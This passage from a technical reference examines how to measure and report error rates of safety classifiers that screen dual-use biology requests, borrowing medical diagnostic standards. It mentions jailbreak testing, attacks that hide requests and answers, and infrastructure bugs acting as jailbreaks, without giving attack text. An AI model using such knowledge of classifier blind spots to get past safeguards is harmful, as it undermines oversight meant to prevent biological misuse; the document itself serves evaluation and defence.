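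These sources can give different labels to the same request, such as the earlier one for molecules that bind to a snake toxin, if the scientist says they are for an antivenom:

| Source of the label | Likely label |
|---|---|
| RefusalBench's rules, based on official lists and databases | Dual-use, so the system should refuse |
| Li and colleagues' table, based on lists and purpose | Lowest severity, because the purpose is defensive |
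| Wintermute and colleagues' experts | Legitimate research |
| Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 | In scope as dual-use molecular design, so the gate should flag it |

A gate that flags this request makes an error under two of the four and a correct decision under the other two.

### How often experts agree

Published measurements of agreement among biologists or chemists are scarce. The most relevant comes from Li and colleagues, who had three PhD candidates with matching backgrounds rate each of 173 model answers to high-risk scientific questions. Alpha for their ratings of overall harm, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 0.568, below the 0.667 that Weidener and colleagues cite as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

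The experts agreed much more on two narrower questions: whether someone could carry out the instructions (alpha 0.811) and how much the answer added to public information (alpha 0.768). Li and colleagues conclude that the experts had been weighing these two things differently. One expert could give the same overall score to an answer with detailed steps towards a minor harm and a vague answer about a terrible weapon, while another could score them very differently.

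This study doesn't show how often experts would agree on whether a gate should block a dual-use request, because the raters judged answers rather than requests. All the questions were also high-risk, which can lower alpha because the scores vary less. Agreement might be higher if the sample included obviously harmless questions. Each item took an average of 1.47 hours to annotate and then went through two rounds of review. Few reviewers of production traffic could spend that long on one exchange, so agreement might be lower in everyday work.

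BioTIER offers some indirect evidence of disagreement. One theme, which Marshall and colleagues keep secret for safety reasons, accounts for 42% to 45% of the prompts that four of the strictest Claude models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models tested answered every prompt in the theme. Marshall and colleagues call this a blind spot, and it may be one, but the developers may instead disagree with the label because they decided the topic isn't dangerous enough to block. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the prompts.

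### How wrong labels change the rates

Take a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign exchanges, and a gate with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. Suppose 5% of the labels in each class are wrong at random:

| True class and label | Exchanges | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, labelled harmful | 950 | 902.5 | 47.5 |
| Benign, labelled harmful | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
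| Benign, labelled benign | 950 | 9.5 | 940.5 |
| Harmful, labelled benign | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 |

The gate flags 57 of the 1,000 exchanges labelled benign, so the measured false-positive rate is 5.7%. It misses 97 of the 1,000 labelled harmful, so the measured false-negative rate is 9.7%, compared with a true rate of 5%. Of the 57 apparent false positives, 47.5 are harmful exchanges mislabelled as benign.

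Label errors can also hide improvements. If a better gate cut the true false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, the rate measured on this test would fall only from 5.7% to 4.8%. Even a perfect gate would have a measured rate of 5%.

On production traffic, wrong labels mainly distort measured sensitivity. The running example has 10 harmful exchanges per million, and the gate catches 8 of them. If reviewers labelled everything and wrongly marked one benign exchange in 100,000 as harmful, they would add about ten wrong labels per million and double the number labelled harmful. The gate would flag almost none of those ten benign exchanges, so its measured sensitivity would be about 40% instead of 80%. If reviewers mislabelled 5% of benign exchanges, it would be below 0.1%. Experts should therefore recheck every exchange that a first reviewer marks as harmful.

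### When the gate and the labels share errors

Random label errors make a good gate look worse, but shared errors can make it look better. Take the same gate and the same 100 wrong labels. This time, suppose the 50 harmful exchanges labelled benign are exactly the 50 that the gate misses, and the 10 benign exchanges it flags are all among those labelled harmful:

| Label errors | Measured false-positive rate | Measured false-negative rate |
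|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 5%, at random | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| 5%, shared with the gate as far as possible | 0.0% | 4.0% |

In the last row, every false positive has disappeared, although the gate still blocks 10 harmless requests.

Errors like these are likely when one policy or a family of related models produces the training data, the labels and the grades. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic data generated from a constitution. For the linear probe, they replaced the original labels with scores from another classifier. They had built that classifier from Claude Sonnet 4, the model whose activations the probe reads. In the attack tests, language models wrote and applied the grading rubrics. If the constitution left out a dangerous technique, the training data would probably lack examples of it. A grader that relied on the same rules might overlook it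 too, and the test would count a successful attack as a failure.

These attack tests were only partly circular, because people wrote the attacks and the rubrics came from an unguarded model's answers to set questions. A grader could therefore recognise a harmful answer that the gate had missed. The tests could still miss some failures, because any crucial step missing from the unguarded model's answers would also be missing from the rubric.

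Using judges from unrelated companies helps. Weidener and colleagues had each model judged by a panel of models from other companies. Li and colleagues used three models to assign severity levels and included all three among the systems they tested. That overlap doesn't affect the refusal rates, but it could affect the harm scores, which depend on the severity levels. Even unrelated models may make the same errors if they learned from similar texts. A panel that agrees on refusals also can't correct a bad rule for labelling harm.

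### Blocks that are wrong but intended

Blocking a harmless question inside Fable 5's "safety margin" of deliberately blocked content is an error when judged by harm, but correct under a policy of blocking the margin. In its post about the August 2026 update, Anthropic also calls flags within the margin "false positives", which doesn't fit its own definition of false positives as flags on out-of-scope content.

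Suppose users send 10,000 harmless biology requests, 1,000 of which fall within the margin. The gate flags 900 of those and 90 of the other 9,000:

| Reference | Benign requests | False positives | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | 10,000 | 990 | 9.9% |
| Policy, with the margin in scope | 9,000 | 90 | 1.0% |

Under the policy, the 100 margin requests that the gate let through also count as misses, although no harm could come from them.

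Engineers have good reason to count a classifier's errors against the written policy. This shows them whether the classifier has learned the rules, and they can check a flag against a written rule more easily than against a user's intentions. Attackers also disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, so a classifier that blocked only content known to be harmful would probably miss some of that work. If the developer has accepted extra blocks on harmless requests for this reason, calling them malfunctions would send engineers looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

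A scientist loses as much time to an intended block as to an accidental one. Counting false positives against the developer's own policy also lets the developer lower its false-positive rate by widening the policy's margin, which makes the product worse for users. The August update narrowed the margin, so a question about lab results that was correctly flagged under the old rules could be a false positive under the new ones. The old gate might have had a low error rate under its own policy even while it blocked almost all biology.

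Counting errors against actual harm gives users a better headline figure than counting them against the policy, because a developer can't change the result by redefining its terms. The reference labels have to come from someone who didn't write the policy. A developer could publish both figures by reporting the flag rate separately for clearly benign, margin and dual-use requests.

### Testing agreement with a policy

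Sandoval and Topcu built a system meant to agree with the policy of the deployer, the company that runs the gate. GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, applies the written policy to each exchange, and its verdict becomes the reference label. Adherence is their term for the share of exchanges on which the gate's final decision matches that label.

Sandoval and Topcu add linear probes to an existing classifier to estimate the chance that its decision conflicts with the policy. If the chance is above 50%, the system reverses the decision. They tested three classifiers on two public data sets, and adherence to the policy rose in all six pairings of classifier and data set. The largest rise was from 78.7% to 92.0%. The corrected classifiers caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe content that the originals had missed, but in half of the pairings they also blocked more safe content.

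They acknowledge that this measures agreement with GPT-5-Nano, which is not quite the same as agreement with the policy. They therefore compared its verdicts with the data sets' human labels:

| Data set | Items | Agreement with human labels | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16,422 | 92.0% | 0.838 |
| WildGuardMix | 11,708 | 93.0% | 0.766 |

WildGuardMix has the higher agreement but the lower kappa, because chance agreement is about 70% there and about 50% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

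Sandoval and Topcu then scored the gates, without retraining them, against the human labels. A gate that copied GPT-5-Nano perfectly would match those labels 92% or 93% of the time, and the corrected gates generally moved towards those levels. In two combinations, the original classifier had matched the human labels better than GPT-5-Nano did, so the correction lowered its agreement with them.

Some of these disagreements may not be mistakes, since the human annotators weren't applying the deployer's policy. The comparison is still a good check that other developers could copy. But both data sets contain general safety conversations, so the results don't show how well GPT-5-Nano would judge a difficult virology request.

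### Better labels

Reviewers can avoid copying the gate's errors by judging each exchange without knowing whether the gate flagged it. They need to see the complete answer, since a reply that stops halfway reveals that the gate flagged it. They should also check cases that automatic graders agree on. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of language models for finance, two models graded the same 3,000 answers. Without seeing the models' verdicts, one of the researchers then labelled all 252 answers they disagreed on and 252 they agreed on.

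When the two groups are weighted by size, the better grader matched the researcher on 91.4% of answers. The published figures imply that both graders contradicted the researcher on the same 5% or so of all answers. If the researcher had checked only the answers on which the graders disagreed with each other, more than half of the better grader's apparent errors would have gone unnoticed.

Using several raters removes many random errors. If three people each mislabel 5% of items independently, their majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. The earlier test would then measure a false-positive rate of 1.7% and a false-negative rate of 5.7%, much closer to the true 1% and 5%. A majority vote doesn't correct errors that all three share. Li and colleagues' results suggest that raters should also answer narrower questions before giving an overall verdict. If they still disagree, the developer can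 report the gate's error rates twice, counting the disputed exchanges first as harmful and then as benign.

A latent class model treats the true label as unknown. Three raters giving yes-or-no answers can produce eight patterns, and because the shares of those patterns add up to 100%, only seven are independent. The model uses these seven numbers to estimate seven unknowns: the share of harmful items, plus a sensitivity and a false-positive rate for each rater. It can therefore estimate the raters' accuracy without a perfect reference, but the simplest version assumes that they make mistakes independently. If two of the raters are related language models that miss the same disguised requests, the latent class model may score their shared answer as correct and count the expert who spotted the danger as wrong.

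Developers can also correct a language model's grades using a smaller sample that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the raw share of answers a model marks as correct is generally biased, because the model makes both kinds of error. The correction uses the Rogan–Gladen formula again, with the grader's error rates in place of the gate's.

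Suppose a grader marks 8% of 10,000 answers as harmful. On human-labelled examples, it marks 90 of 100 harmful answers and 6 of 200 benign ones (3%) as harmful. Corrected for these errors, the share of harmful answers is (8 − 3) / (90 − 3), or 5.7%, with a 95% interval of about 3.1% to 8.4%.

More automatic grading would barely narrow this interval. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that it can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the human-labelled sample. With ten million automatic grades, the margin in this example would shrink only from 2.7 to 2.6 percentage points. If people labelled 2,000 benign examples instead of 200, it would shrink to about 1.1 points.

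The formula also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the labelled ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares the formula with PPI++, a method that uses labelled answers from the system under test. The simplest version of this kind of method measures the error in the grader's total on a random sample and adjusts the full result by that amount. If the grader marks 27 of 300 sampled answers as harmful and people mark 20, the grader overcounts by 2.3 percentage points, so its overall rate of 8% is corrected to 5.7%.

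The first method lets a developer reuse its labelled examples for a new system if the grader's error rates stay the same, but a new gate may change them. A gate that blocks all the obvious attacks leaves only subtle ones for the grader to judge, so a grader that caught 90% of harmful answers from the old system could catch far fewer from the new one.

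## What diagnostic test reporting offers

Readers can check a developer's error rates only if they have the counts behind them. Medicine had the same problem with studies of blood tests and scans, which often left out how the researchers had chosen patients or handled unclear results. In 2003 a group of researchers and journal editors published STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), a list of what every such study should include. Most of it applies to gates with little change, although nobody seems to have written an official version for them.

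### The STARD list

Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, updated the list, which grew from 25 items to 30 and fits on one page. They call the test under study the index test, the disease it should find the target condition, and the best available way to find out who has that disease the reference standard. For a gate, these are the gate itself, a harmful exchange and the reference label. These items matter most for gates:

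| What medical researchers must report | What that means for a gate |
|---|---|
| The intended use of the test and its place among other tests | Whether the classifier blocks on its own or only escalates |
| How, where and when they found participants, and whether these were a consecutive, random or convenience sample | Where the exchanges came from, their dates and the sampling method |
| Both tests, in enough detail for someone to repeat them | The versions of the gate and the policy, and the instructions to labellers |
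| The cut-offs, and whether they fixed these beforehand | The threshold and the data used to set it |
| Whether the people reading one test knew the result of the other | Whether labellers knew what the gate had flagged |
| How they handled unclear and missing results | What happened to refusals, cut-off answers and failed runs |
| How ill the patients were, and what other conditions the rest had | How severe the harmful requests were, and how close the benign ones came to the boundary |
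| A table of test results against the reference standard | The counts of true and false positives and negatives |
| The precision of each estimate | Confidence intervals |

Researchers should also report their planned sample size, include a diagram showing how many participants dropped out at each stage, and say where they registered the study and who funded it. Bossuyt and colleagues added several of these items in 2015. Registration makes disappointing results harder to hide, and a stated hypothesis makes it harder to present a weak result as a success.

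None of the 30 items sets a minimum accuracy or sample size, so a bad study can report all of them, but reporting them lets readers see that the study is bad.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends the STARD checklist to medical AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, the additions cover where the data came from, how people annotated and preprocessed it, how the developers built the algorithm, whether anyone tested it on outside data, and fairness. The checklist also covers how the test fits into an existing or new workflow.

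Some of these additions suit gates well. Preprocessing matters because it can remove the evidence a classifier needs. In Leong's study, the software cut off the harmful part of 200 long documents. Workflow matters because a good classifier can be part of a faulty system. While testing Anthropic's gates, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks, so a report on the classifier alone could miss some of the ways users get past the deployed gate.

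*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* notes that STARD-AI's longer checklist may put researchers off, and that AI may change faster than the checklist does.

### Whether the list improved reporting

The 2003 list helped a little. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which studies reported 1.4 more of its 25 items on average after it appeared (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2). *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* also says that reporting became more complete over the following years. Other campaigns for more transparent research were running in the same period, so the list may not explain all of the improvement.

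Reporting was still incomplete after the 2015 update. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* checked 74 studies of bedside ultrasound, which reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. Only five of the studies cited STARD in their methods. The scorers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.54), so even with a checklist, readers can disagree about whether a study reported an item.

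*Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* found that, for many AI tests, studies reported too few figures to fill in a two-by-two table. The reviewers could rebuild a missing table if they had the sensitivity, the specificity and the numbers of children with and without the diagnosis. For example, 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity among 200 ill and 300 healthy children give 170 true positives, 30 misses, 30 false alarms and 270 true negatives.

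Nobody can do this for OpenAI's 2025 biology gate, because the company published only recall and precision, without the size of the test set.

### What has carried over to gates

The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines for health research, lists versions of STARD for abstracts, for studies that use latent class models and for AI. There appears to be no equivalent for classifiers that gate content, and no AI developer appears to have published a completed STARD checklist for such a classifier.

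Guidance on AI safeguards is more general than STARD and doesn't appear to require a fixed set of counts. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. It recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe them, collect evidence that they are sufficient, plan further checks after release and justify their overall conclusion. The US standards agency NIST has published draft guidance on managing misuse risk, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published reports on safeguards. These documents can help a developer organise its argument that a model is safe enough to release.

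Researchers who test gates have mostly borrowed formulas from medicine. RefusalBench, for example, uses Youden's J and Wilson intervals. Its 15 openly harmful prompts also work like a laboratory's positive controls, which are samples known to contain what the test should find. But a borrowed formula's assumptions may not hold. RefusalBench calculated its Wilson intervals as if the 75 trials of those 15 prompts were independent.

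Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, handle the same problem more carefully. Their rule-based screen for genome-editing plans refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If those plans were independent, the exact form of the rule of three, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), would give a 95% upper bound of 1.03% on the refusal rate. But 280 of the plans came from one template with different gene names filled in, and the other eight came from two more. If each template counts as one observation, n is 3 and the bound is 63%. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues publish both figures and say the effective sample size is closer to three.

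They also wrote down criteria for success and reported three planned upgrades that failed to meet them. In each file of criteria, they state that they wrote it before seeing the results. They point out that a statement inside the file can't prove this. Readers could verify the timing if an outside registry had dated the file.

### One published report, item by item

Cunningham and colleagues' January 2026 paper on Anthropic's gates is worth checking because it is fairly detailed and covers a system built for real users. It is an engineering paper, so a gap in the table below doesn't mean they broke a rule. The entries mainly concern their test on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges.

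| STARD item | What the paper contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A gate for all traffic, in which a probe decides which exchanges a second classifier also scores | Reported |
| How items were selected | Exchanges from testers whose data never went into training, but no dates or number of testers, and no indication of whether this is every such exchange or a sample | Partly reported |
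| Reference label | Language models grade the answers against rubrics, but there is no error rate for the graders | Partly reported |
| Threshold set in advance | Each classifier flags 0.1% of WildChat, a rule that doesn't depend on the attacks, but the weights for combining classifiers came from the test set | Partly reported |
| Blinding | No statement | Absent |
| Undecided results | Filters exclude refusals, but the number is missing and it is unclear whether they stay in the denominator | Partly reported |
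| Planned sample size | No statement | Absent |
| Severity of harmful items | Nothing for the recorded attacks, but some detail for the live ones | Partly reported |
| Full two-by-two counts | None | Absent |
| Intervals | None in the text or tables | Absent |
| Registration | No statement | Absent |
| Funding and other interests | All the authors work at Anthropic, which built the gate | Reported |

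Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. Anthropic must already have the counts, since it calculated attack success rates from them, and anyone with the counts can add confidence intervals. The counts would also show which denominator Anthropic used for the linear probe's 1.4% attack success rate.

Blinding matters even when software does both the flagging and the grading. A developer who rewrites the grading instructions after seeing which attacks got through can bias the evaluation, just as a doctor who already knows the test result can. One sentence saying when the developer finalized the instructions would help.

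The severity of missed attacks is worth reporting because some successful attacks are far more useful to the attacker than others. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that hide both the request and the answer, and measured how well Claude Opus 4 could still answer the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Two gates with the same miss rate can therefore leave different levels of risk, because an attacker who gets through with the first attack has a less capable model than one who gets through with the second.

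The live attacks show a similar difference. Four of the 13 serious failures found in the older design produced harmful answers to all eight test questions, but the final system's single failure did not.

Cunningham and colleagues also don't report results from external evaluation, which STARD-AI adds to the list. In their acknowledgements, they thank the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system, but they don't give those groups' results. Even a count of attempts and successes would be valuable, because these testers don't work for the company whose gate they tested.

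### Grading the risk of bias

Readers who know what researchers did still have to judge how much it could have distorted the result. Medical reviewers use QUADAS-2, a tool published in 2011, to make this judgment. It covers four areas: the selection of patients, the index test, the reference standard, and "flow and timing", which includes whether every patient received both tests and stayed in the analysis. Reviewers answer set questions about each area, then rate its risk of bias as low, high or unclear. For every area except flow and timing, they also rate how well the study fits the question they want to answer. They don't combine the ratings into a score.

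A reviewer might rate Cunningham and colleagues' combined classifiers on the recorded attacks like this:

| Area | Reason | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The harmful items came from paid testers and the harmless ones from an unrelated public chat log | High |
| Index test | The researchers chose the weights on the test set | High |
| Reference standard | Language models assigned the labels, with no published check of their accuracy on these items | Unclear |
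| Flow and timing | Filters excluded an unknown number of refusals, and the researchers cut exchanges to 20,000 tokens | Unclear |

The error can be small even when the rating is high. Choosing the weights on the test set, for example, probably made little difference here. The effect of the selection is harder to guess, because nobody knows how closely paid testers resemble real attackers.

*Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* describes a newer version, QUADAS-3, in which reviewers rate individual estimates rather than whole studies. This approach suits papers on gates, which often report several kinds of test. For example, the linear probe's 1.4% involved no weights for combining classifiers, so its index-test rating could be better than the one in the table.

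A companion tool, QUADAS-C, helps reviewers assess comparisons between tests by checking whether the same patients received every test or researchers assigned patients to tests at random. Cunningham and colleagues ran all their classifiers on the same recorded attacks, so the comparison between classifiers is fairly sound. But they tested their four complete systems in separate and unequal attack campaigns, and a reviewer would probably rate the comparison between those systems as having a high risk of bias. The claim that the final system is the most robust is based on this second comparison.

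### When a system gives no verdict

Gates and language models sometimes return neither a flag nor a clear pass. *BioFirewall* shows how much the result can depend on how researchers handle these cases.

To compare language models with their own screen, Mahaboob Ali and colleagues gave five models the raw sequences of up to 200 proteins. Half were toxins, which served as safe stand-ins for more dangerous agents, and half were harmless. The models had to answer "allow", "flag" or "refuse". This was a test of models as judges of protein sequences, so it doesn't measure any deployed gate. Claude Opus 4.8 often declined to judge the sequence at all:

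| | Flagged | Allowed | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxins | 11 | 18 | 71 | 100 |
| Harmless proteins | 0 | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The same answers support three different detection rates:

| Treatment of cases without a verdict | Toxins detected | Harmless proteins flagged | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 11 of 29 (38%) | 0 of 82 (0%) | 0.38 |
| Counted as allowed | 11 of 100 (11%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 0.11 |
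| Counted as blocked | 82 of 100 (82%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | 0.64 |

The published 95% interval for the 38% rate runs from 21% to 55%. It accounts for the small number of verdicts but not for the decision to drop the other 71 toxins, and both alternative rates fall outside it.

The right rate depends on what the surrounding software does when Opus gives no verdict. Software that lets those requests through stops 11% of the toxins. Software that blocks them stops 82%, along with 18% of the harmless proteins. The 38% describes neither design. It would estimate how well Opus judges all these sequences if Opus had declined at random, but Opus declined four times as often for toxins as for harmless proteins.

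A refusal by Opus is therefore a sign of danger, but it doesn't show that Opus recognised a particular toxin. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues describe a refusal as "a policy response correlated with hazard rather than a hazard determination". In an earlier measurement, the provider's filter had blocked the requests to Opus, so some of the 71 refusals may also have been provider blocks, which the published counts don't separate from refusals by the model itself.

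How cases without a verdict are counted can also change which system looks better. DeepSeek-v4-flash flagged 54 of the 69 toxins it judged and 12 of the 66 harmless proteins, for a J of 0.60. Opus's J is well below that, at 0.38, if cases without a verdict are left out. If its refusals count as blocks, its J is 0.64, slightly above DeepSeek's, but the gap is too small to mean much with so few proteins.

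DeepSeek's 65 missing results need different treatment because they weren't refusals. The researchers never sent 59 of those requests, for reasons they didn't record, and the other six ended in errors. Counting them as blocks would overstate how many requests DeepSeek blocked. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues sensibly record refusals, missing calls, technical failures and scored answers separately.

A model can give a clear verdict for the wrong reason. In a larger test with 844 proteins, Claude Haiku 4.5 allowed all 482 toxins and refused one harmless protein because it treated valid codes for uncertain amino acids as invalid letters. The scoring rules counted this refusal as a detected hazard, so it became a false positive.

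The larger test gave similar detection rates for Opus. Opus detected 28% of the toxins with refusals dropped, 7% with refusals counted as allowed and 83% with refusals counted as blocks. But it declined only 24 of 362 harmless proteins, compared with 18 of 100 in the first test. The larger set included those 100 proteins, so if Opus had declined the same 18 again, it would have declined only six of the other 262. The model or the provider's filter probably behaved differently in the two tests. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues warn that hosted models change and that identical requests don't always get the same verdict, which is a good reason to publish the date of every test.

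Their own protein classifier did better than Opus whether they dropped the refusals or counted them as blocks. In the larger test, with refusals counted as blocks, Opus detected 83.0% of the toxins at an 8% false-positive rate. Their classifier detected 98.8% at the same rate. How refusals are counted therefore doesn't change their main conclusion, but it would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to use Opus as a filter.

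### Diseases don't read the test report

Because attackers adapt to a gate, one could argue that medical reporting rules give its figures a false air of permanence.

A disease can also change so that a test misses it. In 2006 Swedish researchers discovered a strain of chlamydia that lacked the piece of DNA that two commercial tests detected. The strain was more common in counties that used those tests, because infected people there got negative results and went untreated. Measuring a test's accuracy was still worthwhile, and manufacturers changed the tests to detect the new strain.

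Developers can likewise treat a gate's miss rate as a dated result that they need to measure again. The difference is speed, since an attacker can try hundreds of variations in a day. STARD covers dates, but it has no item for how hard someone tried to fool the test. A report on a gate should add how many hours the attackers spent, their skills, what they knew about the gate and how many attempts they could make.

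Medicine also has firmer reference standards, at least for many diseases. A biopsy can be wrong, but the patient either has cancer or doesn't. Whether a request is harmful depends partly on a policy that the developer can rewrite. STARD requires researchers to explain their choice of reference standard when alternatives exist. For a gate, the explanation should include which version of the policy the labellers used.

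### Reporting without revealing the test items

Hospitals can share stored blood samples with other laboratories without helping anyone make a disease harder to detect, but sharing a collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers. The collection would also lose much of its value as a test once developers had trained their classifiers on it.

Most of the items missing from Cunningham and colleagues' paper don't involve the text of the attacks. Medical researchers publish how many patients tested positive while keeping patients' records private. Developers could likewise publish how many exchanges were harmful, how many were flagged and how many had no verdict, while keeping the exchanges themselves private.

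Mahaboob Ali and colleagues published more than counts for their protein classifier. They released the labels, the classifier's scores and the numerical summaries it uses as input, but not the protein sequences. Anyone can recalculate the headline detection rate of 72% from those files. They also listed the database codes of the 200 proteins in the first test. This is reasonable for proteins that are already in a public database, but it wouldn't be for unpublished jailbreaks.

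Some counts could be dangerous to publish. If a developer reported that its gate missed 40 of 50 requests in one disguise, attackers would know which disguise to use. The developer could instead publish the totals and give the breakdown to an outside auditor in confidence. The auditor could also run its own secret test items through the gate and publish only the counts.

Readers of such an audit have to trust the auditor, who may depend on the developer for money or access. If the gate runs on the developer's computers, the developer could record the secret items and train on them, so the auditor would need fresh items for the next test. The audit would still be more informative than a rate that no outsider can check.

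Getting developers to publish more may be harder than deciding what they should publish. Two dozen journals printed the original STARD checklist, and editors could insist on it, yet reporting improved only slightly. AI companies publish most of their safety documents themselves, without an editor. But only a few companies run these classifiers, so a regulator or a few large customers could probably change what most of them report.

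### A minimum report

The following list is original to this reference and draws on STARD and the problems found in published gate figures. It isn't an official standard. The example entries describe the made-up gate from earlier, with some more invented details.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| System, use and dates | The complete gate, version 4, scoring a million exchanges in March without blocking any |
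| Items checked | All 508 flagged exchanges, plus random samples of 1,000 unflagged technical exchanges and 1,000 other unflagged exchanges |
| Reference label | Two biologists per exchange, using version 7 of the policy, without knowing the gate's decisions; they agreed on 93% of the flagged exchanges |
| Threshold | Set in February to flag 0.1% of 200,000 WildChat conversations, then left unchanged |
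| Counts, including undecided cases | Flagged: 8 harmful, 480 benign, 20 undecided. Unflagged and read: 0 harmful, 2,000 benign, 0 undecided |
| Rates and uncertainty | Precision of 1.6% if the undecided cases are benign and 5.5% if they are harmful; at 95% confidence for each sample, up to about 28 technical and 3,000 other misses |
| Attack testing | 40 outside testers, 1,500 hours, one universal jailbreak; testers had the policy but not the scores |
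| Independence | The developer ran the test, and an outside auditor relabelled 200 exchanges |

The production counts and the attack results need separate rows because they measure different things. In this example, the audit found no misses in 2,000 unflagged exchanges, but a tester found a jailbreak that works on every question.
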